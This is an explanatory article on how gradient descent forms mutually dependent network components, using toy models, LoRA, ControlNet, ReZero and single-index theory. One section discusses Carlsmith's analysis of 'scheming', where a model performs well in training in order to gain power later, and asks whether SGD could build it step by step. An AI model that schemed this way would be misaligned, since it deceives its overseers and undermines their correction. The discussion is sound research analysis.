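# Weak gradients and coordination barriers: can training build parts that are useless apart?

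## How gradient descent treats one part while its partner is missing

A coordination barrier occurs in neural network training when one component is hard to form because a second component, which it needs to be useful, does not exist yet. Researchers who study the insides of trained networks keep finding mechanisms made of such mutually dependent components. Ordinary training produced them, even though it changes a network's parameters only a little at a time and only in directions that help immediately. Theory partly explains why this works so often and why it sometimes fails.

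A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model is a neural network with billions of weights that computes, from a stretch of text, a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on its training task. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Training usually starts from random weights. At each step, the training program computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change if each weight alone moved slightly. The program then moves all the weights at once, each in the direction that lowers the loss and by a small amount proportional to the rate computed for it. This procedure is called gradient descent, and the constant of proportionality is called the step size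 or learning rate.

Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would be too slow, so in practice each step uses a small random sample of examples, called a minibatch or batch. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The gradient from one batch equals the population gradient, which is the average over the whole data distribution, plus an error that depends on which examples were sampled. This error is called batch noise, and quadrupling the batch size halves it.

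A circuit is a group of components in a network that together carry out an identifiable algorithm. Two components are part and partner if they lower the loss only, or mostly, when both are present.

### The puzzle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to add numbers modulo a prime, and then worked out the algorithm the networks had learned. In an appendix they label as speculation, they ask more generally how gradient descent, which is continuous and needs a slope to follow, can find an algorithm, whose discrete steps are worthless without one another. Their example is a circuit of two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. One head marks each position with the token before it, and the other uses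 those marks to continue a sequence that has occurred earlier. They argue that before either head exists, no gradient favours either one, so gradient descent "should never discover this circuit", although language models do form it.

Nanda and colleagues give three candidate explanations. The first is that rough versions of the parts are present from the start. On this account, a random layer is a superposition of many fragments of possible circuits. Training reinforces the fragments of useful circuits because their gradients, though very noisy, have an average slightly different from zero, while the gradients for other fragments average out to zero. They call this the lottery ticket explanation, after a 2018 hypothesis by Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin. They use the name loosely, since the original hypothesis was about pruning and said that large random networks contain small subnetworks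 that would train well alone.

The second candidate is a random walk. The weights change randomly until two half-formed heads happen to work together, and gradient descent then finishes forming them. The third is an analogy with biological evolution, in which each part was useful on its own before the others existed, as a light-sensitive membrane was useful before there was a lens.

A toy task suggests that the third explanation is incomplete. Nanda and colleagues trained a model on sequences of random tokens in which one stretch occurs twice. The previous token in such data carries no information about the next one, so a head that looks up the previous token cannot lower the loss alone, and the second head has nothing to read until the first exists. The circuit formed anyway. They object to the random walk explanation on the grounds that a working circuit is a very small target. They add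 that in the modular addition networks, their measures of the inner mechanism improved steadily well before performance on unseen sums did, which would not happen if the network had found the circuit by chance. Their set-up strengthens the objection, because the main runs computed the gradient over the entire training set at every step and so had no batch noise to drive a random walk.

They therefore favour the lottery ticket explanation, but suspect that all three contribute. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens already passes on a little information about the previous token, mixed with information about the others. A second head that reads this output benefits slightly, and benefits more if the first head happens to favour the previous token. On this account, the partner is partly present from the start, and the next question is how much difference that makes.

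### A worked example with two parts

Let *p* measure how complete one part is, from 0 (absent) to 1 (finished), and let *q* do the same for its partner. Suppose that training raises the quantity

V = 4pq − c(p + q),

where V is the reduction in loss that the pair brings about. The first term rewards only the product. The constant *c* is a cost that each part carries whether or not the other is there, for instance because a half-built part feeds junk into later layers. A finished pair is worth 4 − 2c.

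Gradient descent on the loss moves *p* in proportion to the slope of V with respect to *p*, which is 4q − c. By symmetry the push on *q* is 4p − c. The size of *p* does not appear in its own push at all. Whether the part grows depends entirely on the state of its partner:

| State of the partner | Push on *p* when c = 0 | Push on *p* when c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 0 | −1 |
| q = 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.96 |
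| q = 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| q = 1 | 4 | 3 |

The entries show three situations. When c = 0 and the partner is absent, the part has a zero gradient, so a small change to it leaves the expected loss unchanged to first order. When c = 0 and one per cent of the partner is present by chance, the part has a weak gradient, which pushes it slightly but consistently towards its useful form. When c = 1, the part has an opposing gradient, which shrinks it until the partner passes 0.25. These situations lead to very different outcomes, though descriptions of the puzzle tend to call all three "no gradient".

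When p = q = 0 and c = 0, both slopes are zero. Changing both parts together can still raise V, even though neither change matters alone. The first-order effect of the joint change is zero because it is the sum of the two separate effects, but the second-order effect is positive. Raising both parts by 0.01 raises V by 4 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0004, and raising both by 0.1 raises it by 0.04. The loss therefore has a downhill route that starts with zero slope. A point where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads downhill is a saddle point. Gradient descent that starts exactly on this one stays there, since it responds only to slopes.

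With *c* = 0, training is stuck only at the point where both parts are exactly absent. If *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0, the push on *p* is zero but the push on *q* is 0.04, so *q* begins to grow. Once *q* has grown a little, *p* grows too.

Now let both parts start equal and small. The push on each is four times its current size, so growth is exponential. With a step size of 0.01, every step multiplies both parts by 1.04. From a start of 0.01 the pair reaches completion in about 117 steps. From a start of 0.0001, a hundred times smaller, it takes about 235, which is only twice as long. In continuous time the formula is

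T = ¼ ln(1/p₀),

with p₀ the starting size, and the logarithm of 10,000 is twice the logarithm of 100. This is the central fact about weak gradients in two-part products. The starting push can be feeble without making the wait long, because the push grows along with the parts.

The same arithmetic produces the loss curve often seen when a circuit forms. Starting from 0.0001, both parts need three quarters of the steps to reach 0.1. V is then 0.04, one per cent of its final value of 4, and the other 99 per cent arrives in the last quarter. The loss therefore stays nearly flat for a long time and then falls suddenly, even though the parts grow by four per cent a step throughout.

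With c = 1, the outcome depends on where the pair starts. Along the line p = q, V falls from 0 to −0.25 at p = 0.25, climbs back to 0 at p = 0.5, and reaches 2 at p = 1. Training therefore completes a pair that starts with both parts at 0.26 but eliminates one that starts at 0.24. When p and q are unequal, the pair forms if their sum starts above 0.5 and vanishes if it starts below. The state with both parts absent is now a local minimum of the loss, so any small change from it increases the loss, even though a much better state exists elsewhere.

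### Products of weights in trained networks

The example is not far from real training. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, analysed networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. In such a network an input pattern affects the output only through a product of two strengths, *a* from the input to the hidden layer and *b* from the hidden layer to the output. For suitably aligned starting weights they derived

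τ da/dt = b(s − ab),  τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where *s* is how strongly the input pattern and the output pattern go together in the data and τ is the inverse of the learning rate. While both strengths are small, the product *ab* is negligible and the push on *a* is simply *s* times *b*. That is the V example with c = 0 and with *s* in place of 4. The factor in brackets adds what V leaves out, a push that fades as the pair finishes its job.

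The equations have an exact solution. For equal strengths with product u = ab, the time to get from u₀ to u₁ is

t = (τ/2s) ln[ u₁(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u₁)) ].

With *s* = 1 and both strengths starting at 0.01, the pair is half learned after 4.6τ. Starting from 0.0001, it takes 9.2τ, so a start 100 times smaller doubles the wait, as before. Halving *s* nearly doubles it too. So, at least for products of two, weakening a relationship in the data slows learning far more than shrinking the starting weights by the same factor. Saxe and colleagues also ran simulations from small random weights, without the special alignment, and the curves stayed close to the formula. A network with a nonlinear hidden layer behaved similarly on the same task, though they warn that this probably depends on the problem.

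He, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a more direct result for a nonlinear network in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained two-layer networks with 512 hidden neurons to add modulo 23. A random list of weights is a sum of waves of different frequencies, so each neuron starts with a faint wave of every frequency in its input weights and another in its output weights. The two waves of one frequency act as part and partner, and they work together only if their phases match, meaning that the output phase is twice the input phase. The paper shows that when the starting weights are small, the frequencies hardly affect one another. The cosine of a pair's phase mismatch sets how fast the two magnitudes grow, and the sine sets how fast the phases turn towards a match.

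A frequency that starts large and nearly in phase grows exponentially faster than the rest and comes to dominate the neuron. One that starts more than a quarter-turn out of phase has a negative cosine, so its magnitudes shrink until the phases have turned far enough for growth to begin. This opposing push is temporary, unlike the one in the V example with c = 1, because the same gradient also corrects the phase mismatch. The proof covers gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no batch noise, and it assumes a squaring nonlinearity in place of the usual one. Under those assumptions, it establishes the lottery ticket explanation as a theorem, since the random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron will use and noise plays no role.

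*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) extends the picture to two-layer networks more generally. It treats training from very small weights as an alternation between plateaus and drops in the loss. During a plateau, each dormant neuron turns towards its most useful direction, with almost no effect on the loss. When one of them becomes active, the loss drops quickly, and another plateau follows.

A sharp drop in the loss is therefore weak evidence that anything inside the network happened suddenly. The exponential growth of a single pair is enough to produce one. Many gradual changes can also add up to one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes controlled experiments in which many attention heads took on their function gradually and only their combined contribution looked abrupt.

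### Fixed correlations and batch noise

Random starting weights and random batches affect a part differently. The starting weights are drawn only once. If they happen to give the partner a one per cent overlap with its useful form, that overlap is still there at the next step, and the push on the part has the same sign every time. Such accidental overlaps are practically never exactly zero, though their size in a network with thousands of dimensions is a separate calculation. Batch noise is drawn afresh at every step, so its pushes largely cancel.

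If *q* is held at 0.01, the true push on *p* is 0.04. Batch noise with a typical size of 1 is 25 times larger, so it hides the push in any single step. Over *n* steps, however, the pushes add up to 0.04*n*, while the noise adds up to only about the square root of *n*. The two are equal after 625 steps, and after 10,000 steps the push has contributed 400 units and the noise about 100. In a real run, the push outgrows the noise even faster, because *q* grows in the meantime.

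Batch noise clearly helps when both parts sit exactly at the saddle point, because any disturbance moves them off it, after which the gradient can move them further. Otherwise, the evidence suggests it plays a minor role. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) trained image models and a small language model with different batch sizes. With each example seen only once, as is common in training large language models, the only advantage of small batches was that each step took less compute. Raising the batch size partway through a noisy run made the loss drop promptly and then follow the curve of a run that had used large batches from the start, shifted in time. With the same data seen repeatedly, noise did change where training ended up. In both cases, the total loss averages over a huge number of abilities, so it could easily fail to reflect a single circuit that formed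 in only some of the noisy runs.

An experiment on a single ability avoids that problem. Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, trained a small transformer on strings that each had several equally likely answers, plus a selector token that determined which one was right. The model first learned to assign equal probability to each candidate. It then stayed on a plateau for thousands of steps before it suddenly began to use the selector. Raising the learning rate, which also raises the noise, lengthened the plateau, so the model needed 3.6 times as much data to leave it. Smaller batches had a milder effect in the same direction. If the plateau were a local minimum, more noise should have shortened it. Curvature measurements also indicate that the plateau was a saddle, with a downhill direction roughly 500 times shallower than the steepest uphill one.

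In the same runs, training on the plateau looked like a random walk. Successive steps pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine of about 0.04 between them, and the cosine jumped to about 0.8 at the transition. Yet an attention head that routes the selector was already forming, and its effect became measurable about halfway through the wait for the loss to fall. A weak, steady gradient under heavy noise would produce this pattern. The evidence is only suggestive, because most of the runs used a single random seed and changing the learning rate alters more than the noise. It does fit the theoretical analysis of another task in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022), which argues that SGD steadily amplifies a signal that the population gradient contains from the start, rather than finding the hidden solution by "stumbling in the dark".

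By contrast, Dong (2026) holds in *The Kinetics of Training* that the last missing parts of a circuit line up in one rare chance event, and that getting all but one of them right brings no benefit. This is a pure random walk, in which the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of missing parts. The mathematics favours the lottery ticket account for two-part products like the ones above, but it is less informative about circuits whose partial versions really do bring no benefit.

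### Slowdowns and walls

How much a coordination barrier matters depends on how much it lengthens training. A slowdown is a barrier that training crosses within a feasible number of steps. A practical wall is one that training would eventually cross, but only after more steps than anyone could feasibly run. An absolute wall is one that the given training procedure never crosses, however long it runs.

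The V example contains all of them. With c = 0, a start of 0.0001 means a slowdown of some hundred steps compared with a start of 0.01. With c = 1 and no noise, any start with p + q below 0.5 faces an absolute wall. Add batch noise to the same case and the wall becomes a matter of degree, since a long enough run of lucky batches can carry the pair over the hump. A standard estimate from physics, Kramers's formula for escape over a barrier, says that the waiting time contains the factor

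exp(2h / ησ²),

where *h* is the height of the hump (0.25 here), η the step size and σ the size of the noise. With a step size of 0.01 and noise of size 2, the factor is about 270,000. With noise of size 1 it is about 5 × 10²¹. Halving the noise turns a long wait into a practical wall.

Noise therefore helps training overcome an opposing gradient but helps little when the gradient is weak, so Sahasrabudhe could use noise to tell a saddle point from a local minimum.

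At most saddle points, a zero gradient is not an absolute barrier to training. A saddle is strict if the loss curves downward in at least one direction, as it does in the V example when both parts rise together from zero. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) proves that if all the saddles of a smooth loss are strict, gradient descent from a random start, with small constant steps, almost surely does not end at one. It reaches a local minimum, or the loss falls without limit. This does not guarantee that training builds both parts, for two reasons. The local minimum may be the state in which both parts are absent, as with c = 1. The saddle also may not be strict, since a product of three or more parts has no downward curvature at zero.

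The theorem also sets no limit on the waiting time. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017) constructs simple two-dimensional losses on which the wait is exponentially long. In one of them, the starting point lies in an extremely thin band around the line that leads straight into the saddle. The distance from that line grows by a constant factor at each step, so the wait is very long only if the band is extremely thin. According to the paper, such a start is unlikely in practice.

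In a second construction, a long slope leads down to the saddle and squeezes an ordinary range of starting points into the thin band. For a pair of parts, the equivalent would be an early period of training that shrinks both. If both parts halve at each of 100 steps and later regrow at four per cent a step, they need almost 1,800 steps to recover their original size. So what happens to the parts before they become useful can matter more than how small they were at random initialisation.

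### Why alignment researchers care

The question bears on one of the main worries about advanced AI. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether training might produce a model that performs well during training in order to gain power later, which Carlsmith calls scheming. He put the probability at about 25 per cent if baseline methods are used to train goal-directed models that are somewhat above human level and understand their own situation.

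One route to scheming begins with a model whose goal is short-term and earns less than full reward. Replacing that goal with a suitable long-term one would increase reward by giving the model a reason to do well in training. Carlsmith doubts that gradient descent can detect this improvement, because it responds to the effects of tiny changes to the weights. Slightly lengthening the model's time horizon may not help if the model still cannot escape modification within the longer period. Similarly, he argues, no tiny change to the synapses of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family would make him devote himself to the far future.

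Carlsmith's *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes* applies the point to an example from Evan Hubinger. A model that cares about collecting gold coins in the current episode (roughly, the period whose consequences training rewards or penalises) comes to care about gold coins over all time. Removing the time limit is one simple change when described in words, but for gradient descent to make it, each small piece of the change would have to raise reward. The difficulty grows if the model also lacks the ability to reason from a distant goal to good behaviour now, because training would then have to build that as well.

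In the terms of the V example, the long-term goal is *p* and the strategic understanding that makes it useful is *q*. Carlsmith's discussion gives reasons to think that *c* is above zero. Before a model understands its situation, training penalises a long-term goal whenever the goal leads it to give up reward in the current episode. Even afterwards, scheming requires extra reasoning, which may reduce performance. These opposing gradients are a stronger obstacle than having no gradient at all.

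He does not rule the route out. He says it is hard to judge by intuition whether a path of small improvements connects two points in a space with so many dimensions, and that people once wrongly thought no such path could have led to the evolution of eyes. Training may work as well as it does because such spaces offer unexpected paths. He also describes a mixed case in which some long-term drive arises for other reasons, among many competing drives, and already produces a little scheming. Gradient descent would then only have to strengthen something that exists and is already rewarded. He calls incrementalism "a relatively strong objection" to stories in which training creates the long-term goal because scheming is rewarded, but it has much less force where the goal arises for other reasons.

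The two-part example supports Carlsmith's caution in one respect, because the partner can develop before the part does. He notes that ordinary text prediction may already bring a capable model close to understanding its situation, in which case *q* is large before the goal begins to change. But V also rests on the assumption that, once the partner is present, a part brings benefit in proportion to its size. If a longer time horizon brings no benefit until it extends past the moment when the model could escape modification, the gradient on *p* stays at zero however complete the partner is, and a small random head start would not help.

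## Adapters that start with one part at zero

When engineers add new components to a network that already works, they sometimes want it to behave exactly as before until training has changed the additions. A simple way to do this is to let the additions act only through a product and deliberately start one factor of that product at zero. The other factor then has a zero gradient at the start of training. Because the designers know exactly which part is missing, researchers can use these cases to follow a coordination barrier step by step.

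The best-known case is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed it as a cheap way to fine-tune a language model, that is, to continue training a finished model on a narrower task. LoRA freezes a large weight matrix W₀ and adds a trainable correction, so that an input *x* produces the output

h = W₀x + BAx.

The matrix *A* compresses the *n* numbers of the input into *r* numbers, and *B* expands these back to *n*. The rank *r* is small. In GPT-3, where *n* is 12,288, a full weight matrix has about 151 million entries, while a correction of rank 4 has about 98,000. Hu and colleagues fill *A* with random numbers and *B* with zeros. The product *BA* is therefore zero, so fine-tuning starts from the unchanged model.

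### The first two steps

Let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output *h* on one training example. Leaving out a constant that LoRA puts in front of *BA*, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂B = g(Ax)ᵀ,  ∂L/∂A = Bᵀg xᵀ.

The gradient on *A* contains *B* as a factor, and the gradient on *B* contains *A*. When *B* is zero, the gradient on *A* is therefore exactly zero on every example, but the gradient on *B* is not, because a random *A* turns practically any input into a nonzero output. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) proves this as a lemma for every matrix in the network that has an adapter.

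One step of gradient descent with learning rate η leaves *A* where it was and moves *B* to −ηg(Ax)ᵀ. If the second step uses the same example, and g′ is the new output gradient, the gradient on *A* becomes

−η(g·g′)(Ax)xᵀ.

After a small step, *g*′ is close to *g*, so the gradient on *A* is no longer zero. *A* started nonzero, so *B* moved on the first step, and the gradient on *A* was zero only for that step. *A* still starts slowly, because its gradient is proportional to η and the update multiplies it by η again.

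In the two-part example V = 4pq, the pair takes about 117 steps when both parts start at 0.01, and about 135 when *q* starts at exactly zero instead. At first only *q* grows, but the two soon become nearly equal, at half the size they would otherwise have had. Doubling takes about 18 steps, so the delay is the same however small *p* is at the start. Removing one part completely therefore delays the pair far less than shrinking both parts a hundredfold.

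A gradient taken at the first step can still mislead researchers who use it to judge which weights matter. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) describes this error in a method that ranks LoRA's weights by their gradients. At the start of training, the method gives every entry of *A* an importance of zero and selects only from *B*. The entries of *A* score zero because *B* is still zero, and their scores do not measure how useful *A* will be once *B* has grown.

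### Starts that training cannot leave

If *A* and *B* both start at zero, both gradients are zero at every step, as at the saddle point of the two-part example. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024) note in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* that "no learning occurs" from this start. *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) finds the same result in continuous time.

Batch noise does not move the pair off this saddle. It would in the simple example, where noise was an independent random push to each part, but in LoRA the noise comes from differences between the gradients of individual examples. Each of those gradients contains *A* or *B* as a factor, so here they are all zero and there is no noise. Adam, the optimiser most people use with LoRA, does not help either. It rescales each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, but a gradient that has always been zero stays zero,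 so the weights do not move.

Training cannot proceed if both matrices start at zero, but small random numbers in either one remove this barrier. *Stable-LoRA* (2026) rejects starting both at zero for this reason, even though its analysis of numerical stability would favour it.

Randomness is also needed to make the rows of *A* differ from one another. Write aᵢ for the *i*-th row of *A* and bᵢ for the *i*-th column of *B*. Each aᵢ and bᵢ form a part and partner, and the whole correction is the sum of *r* such pairs. The gradients for one pair are

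∂L/∂bᵢ = (aᵢ·x)g,  ∂L/∂aᵢ = (bᵢ·g)x.

If two pairs start with identical values, they receive identical gradients on every batch and stay identical. If *B* starts at zero and every row of *A* is the same random vector, the loss falls during training, but all *r* pairs act as a single larger pair and the correction never exceeds rank one. If the task needs two independent corrections of equal size and the loss is the squared error, half of the removable loss remains however long training runs. A falling loss therefore doesn't show that training can remove the rest. Drawing the rows of *A* independently prevents this limit.

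### ControlNet and ReZero

ControlNet applies the same idea to image generation. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, wanted the image generator Stable Diffusion to follow a sketch, an edge map or a body pose as well as a text prompt. They froze the original network, made a trainable copy of its encoding layers and joined the two with "zero convolutions". These are layers that apply the same small weight matrix and bias at every position in the image, with all of those numbers starting at zero. In slightly simplified notation, each block computes

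y = F(x) + Z₂(F′(x + Z₁(c))),

where *F* is the frozen block, F′ its trainable copy, *c* the encoded sketch, and Z₁ and Z₂ the zero convolutions. Since Z₂ starts at zero, the output is initially just F(x).

In their supplement, Zhang and colleagues explain why a layer of zeros can learn. For an input *I*, a convolution with weights *W* and bias *b* returns b + WI. The derivative with respect to *I* is *W*, which starts at zero, so at first no gradient passes through to earlier layers. But the derivative with respect to *W* is *I*, so if the input is nonzero, one training step makes *W* nonzero and gradients can then pass through.

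This argument also gives the order in which the parts of the whole block begin to change. Only Z₂ changes at the first step. Gradients reach the copy F′ and the other convolution, Z₁, at the second step, and the small network behind Z₁ that encodes the sketch at the third. This sequence depends on F′ producing useful features of *x* from the start. If Z₁ were connected directly to Z₂, the weights of Z₂ would receive only zeros as input and those of Z₁ would receive no gradient, so only the bias of Z₂ could ever change.

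Zhang and colleagues report that ControlNets learn to follow a sketch suddenly, typically between 5,000 and 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, and in one run at about step 6,133. The exact zeros are gone after three steps, so they cannot by themselves explain a delay of thousands of steps. A product that grows steadily from a tiny size would produce a similar delay and sudden change, but the evidence for the change is a series of generated images, which does not show how the weights grew.

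The zero start also prevents damage. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the zero convolutions with randomly initialised ones, the results fell to about the level of a version that had a single convolution layer in place of each trainable copy. They infer that noise from the random layers destroyed the copy's pretrained abilities during fine-tuning. The comparison rests on sample images, but it suggests that engineers accept a brief zero gradient because a random connection would add noise to a working network from the first step, a harm like *c* in the earlier example.

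ReZero puts a whole layer behind one number. Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *ReZero is All You Need*, let each layer compute

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + αᵢF(xᵢ),

with the gate αᵢ starting at zero. The gradient on every weight inside *F* contains αᵢ as a factor and so is zero at first. The gradient on αᵢ is the inner product of F(xᵢ) with the gradient arriving from later layers, which is generally not zero. The gate moves first, and the weights inside the layer follow.

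A toy version of their argument shows why it helps to start the gate at zero. The network has *L* layers that share one weight *w* and one gate α, so its output is (1 + αw)ᴸ times its input. With 32 layers, *w* = 1 and α = 1, it multiplies its input by about four billion, and gradient descent needs a learning rate that shrinks exponentially with depth. With α = 0, the output equals the input, and the first update changes only the gate.

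In the ReZero experiments, a 32-layer fully connected network using the method fitted CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, 7 to 15 times faster than the alternatives. A 12-layer transformer using it converged 56 per cent faster on Wikipedia text. Starting a part at zero is not enough to produce this gain. In a 56-layer image network, ReZero took about 15 passes through the data to reach 80 per cent accuracy, and the unmodified network took about 20. Another method, which starts the scale of a normalisation layer at zero, took about 39.

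### What the zero costs in practice

Hayou and colleagues show that in wide networks it matters which of LoRA's two matrices starts at zero, even though their gradient formulas look symmetric. Adam moves every entry of *A* by roughly the learning rate η per step, whatever the size of its gradient. Each entry of *Ax* is a sum of *n* terms, and because the update lines up with *x*, the sum changes by about ηn. If *B* started at zero, its entries are still only about η after a few steps, so the output changes by about η²n, and training is stable up to a learning rate of about 1/√n. If *A* started at zero, *B* has entries of ordinary size from the start. The output then changes by about ηn, which limits the learning rate to about 1/n, and at that rate *B* hardly moves from its random values. With *n* at 4,096, the two limits differ by a factor of 64, apart from constants that the theory does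 not determine.

Their experiments agree in direction. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with rank-8 adapters on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Starting *B* at zero gave 90.69 per cent accuracy, against 89.47 for starting *A* at zero, and its best learning rate was eight times as high. On QNLI, an easier task, accuracy was again higher with *B* at zero, but the best learning rates were equal. Llama-7b, fine-tuned on general instructions, was also slightly more accurate with *B* at zero, with no difference in the best learning rate.

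Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, found a larger gap for Llama-3.2-1B. The best learning rate was more than ten times smaller with *A* starting at zero than with *B* starting at zero, although the two set-ups also multiplied *BA* by different constants.

A third option is to start neither matrix at zero. *ConsNoTrainLoRA* (2025) argues that the initial zero gradient on *A* can slow convergence, while the survey *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) adds that nonzero starts risk instability. In *Beyond Zero Initialization*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave *A* and *B* random values of equal variance and subtracted the starting product from the frozen weights, so the model still began unchanged. Compared with a zero start, this raised T5-Base's accuracy on four language-understanding tasks by up to 10 per cent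 at small learning rates, but only about 1 per cent near the best learning rate. On QNLI, at a learning rate of 0.0000003, it also nearly halved the training time. These results fit the calculation above, because the first movement of *A* is proportional to η² when *B* starts at zero but to η when *B* is nonzero, and this difference matters most when η is tiny.

Starting one of LoRA's two matrices at zero slows training, but only slightly when the learning rate is well tuned. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) compared plain LoRA with nine variants, five of which start both matrices away from zero, on models from 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. With each method at its best learning rate, peak performance differed by only 1 to 2 per cent. For Qwen3-0.6B on mathematics, the whole range was 0.84 per cent, even though some of the best learning rates differed tenfold. They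 also checked 64 earlier LoRA studies and found that fewer than 30 per cent had tuned the learning rate, so some reported advantages of nonzero starts may come from a better-suited rate.

### Why almost any partner will do

LoRA's barrier is so low partly because *B* can work with almost any *A*. After the first step, the adapter changes the output for an input x′ by

−η(Ax·Ax′)g.

For the training example, where x′ = x, this points exactly opposite to *g*, and so in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, whenever *Ax* is not zero. A random *A* with enough rows also roughly preserves which inputs resemble each other, so similar inputs receive similar corrections. Training could therefore use *A* to improve *B* from the start, even though *A* had no effect on the output while *B* was zero.

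Freezing *A* at its random values tests this directly. Hayou and colleagues cite a variant, LoRA-FA, that freezes *A* and trains only *B*, with a small loss in performance. This is consistent with the analysis by Chen and colleagues, which finds that when *B* starts at zero, training *A* contributes less as the rank grows, until *A* acts almost as a fixed random projection.

ReZero has less freedom because its gate is a single number that can only scale the random layer's output. The gate's first gradient therefore depends on how well that output happens to match the change that would reduce the loss.

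In many circuits, a part needs a specific partner. In the two-head circuit that Nanda and colleagues discuss, if training changes the earlier head so that it marks something other than the previous token, the later head still has nothing to use. More generally, suppose the gradient on a part is proportional to the overlap between its partner's weights and one particular direction. The partner's weights can then move a long way in any of the thousands of directions orthogonal to that one, and the gradient on the part will remain exactly zero.

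## Finding one hidden direction among thousands

How much a random start helps training depends on how much it happens to overlap with the useful direction and on how the gradient grows with that overlap. Theorists can calculate both in the single-index model.

In this model, an input *x* is a list of *d* independent numbers drawn from the standard normal distribution. Its label is y = f(θ·x), where *f* is a known function of one variable and θ is an unknown direction, a vector of length 1. The simplest learner is a single neuron that computes f(w·x), with *w* also of length 1. Training has to turn *w* towards θ, and the overlap m = w·θ measures how closely they align.

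### How large a random overlap is

The squares of a unit vector's overlaps with *d* perpendicular directions add up to 1. A random vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so each square averages 1/d and a typical overlap is about 1/√d, or 0.01 when *d* is 10,000.

Drawing many vectors improves on this only slightly. Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping mediocrity*, note that √d times the starting overlap follows the standard normal distribution when *d* is large. The largest of *M* such draws is about √(2 ln M), so the best of *M* random neurons has an overlap of about

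√(2 ln M / d).

For *d* = 10,000, the best of a thousand neurons has an overlap of about 0.037 with the hidden direction, and the best of a million about 0.053. Reaching 0.5 by luck would take more than 10⁶⁰⁰ draws. A wide layer therefore contains many neurons that weakly match the right direction but none that match it well. This supports the objection by Nanda and colleagues that a working circuit is too unlikely to arise by chance.

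### From overlap to gradient

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, worked out how the gradient depends on the overlap. They write *f* as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are, up to scaling, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. For a normally distributed *z*, any two of these polynomials are uncorrelated. The neuron's input w·x and the hidden quantity θ·x have correlation *m*, and the average product of the *j*-th polynomial of one with the *j*-th polynomial of the other is mʲ. Products of different polynomials average to zero. Apart from a constant for noise in the labels, the expected squared error is therefore

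L(m) = 2 Σ uⱼ² (1 − mʲ),

where uⱼ is the coefficient of the *j*-th polynomial in *f*.

The information exponent *p* is the smallest *j* of at least 1 for which uⱼ is not zero. (It has nothing to do with the part *p* in the two-part example.) When *m* is small, that term outweighs all the later ones, and the push on the overlap is about

−dL/dm ≈ 2p uₚ² mᵖ⁻¹.

With p = 1, there is a push even at zero overlap, so there is no coordination barrier. The functions x, x³ and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, all have p = 1. With p = 2, as for x², the push is proportional to *m*. The gradient on any single weight is then proportional to *m* times the matching entry of θ, so each weight gets a useful push only to the extent that the other weights, taken together, already point the right way. As in the two-part example without a cost, *m* grows exponentially.

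Small changes to *f* can raise the exponent. Both x and x³ have exponent 1, but x³ − 3x has exponent 3 because the two terms' correlations with the hidden quantity cancel. The push is then proportional to *m*², as it would be in a product of three equal parts. At an overlap of 0.01, it is 10,000 times weaker than for p = 1, ignoring constants.

If time is measured in units such that dm/dt = mᵖ⁻¹, an overlap m of 0.01 grows to 1 in about 1 unit for p = 1, 4.6 for p = 2, 99 for p = 3 and 5,000 for p = 4. For p = 3, the overlap takes nine tenths of that time to grow from 0.01 to 0.1, and for x³ − 3x the loss has by then fallen by only 0.1 per cent of its eventual drop. Zero overlap is a strict saddle only when p = 2, so the theorem on strict saddles does not guarantee escape for larger p.

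### How many examples the search takes

These waits assume the population gradient. In one-pass training each step uses one fresh example, and the noise in its gradient raises the cost.

Let the step size be η/d. For *p* of 3 or more, the useful push alone needs about dᵖᐟ²/η steps to build a large overlap from 1/√d. Each example also adds a random error of about η/d to the overlap, and after *T* steps these errors add up to about η√T/d. This total stays below the starting overlap as long as *T* is less than d/η². The push has enough steps within that limit only if η is no larger than about d¹⁻ᵖᐟ², and at that η it needs about dᵖ⁻¹ steps. For *p* = 3 and *d* = 10,000, η must drop from 1 to 0.01 because of the noise, which raises the number of steps from a million to 100 million.

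Ben Arous and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, these numbers of examples are both sufficient and necessary for the algorithm they study:

| Exponent *p* | Example of *f* | mᵖ⁻¹ at m = 0.01 | Examples needed | With d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x³ | 1 | d | 10,000 |
| 2 | x² | 0.01 | d ln d | 92,000 |
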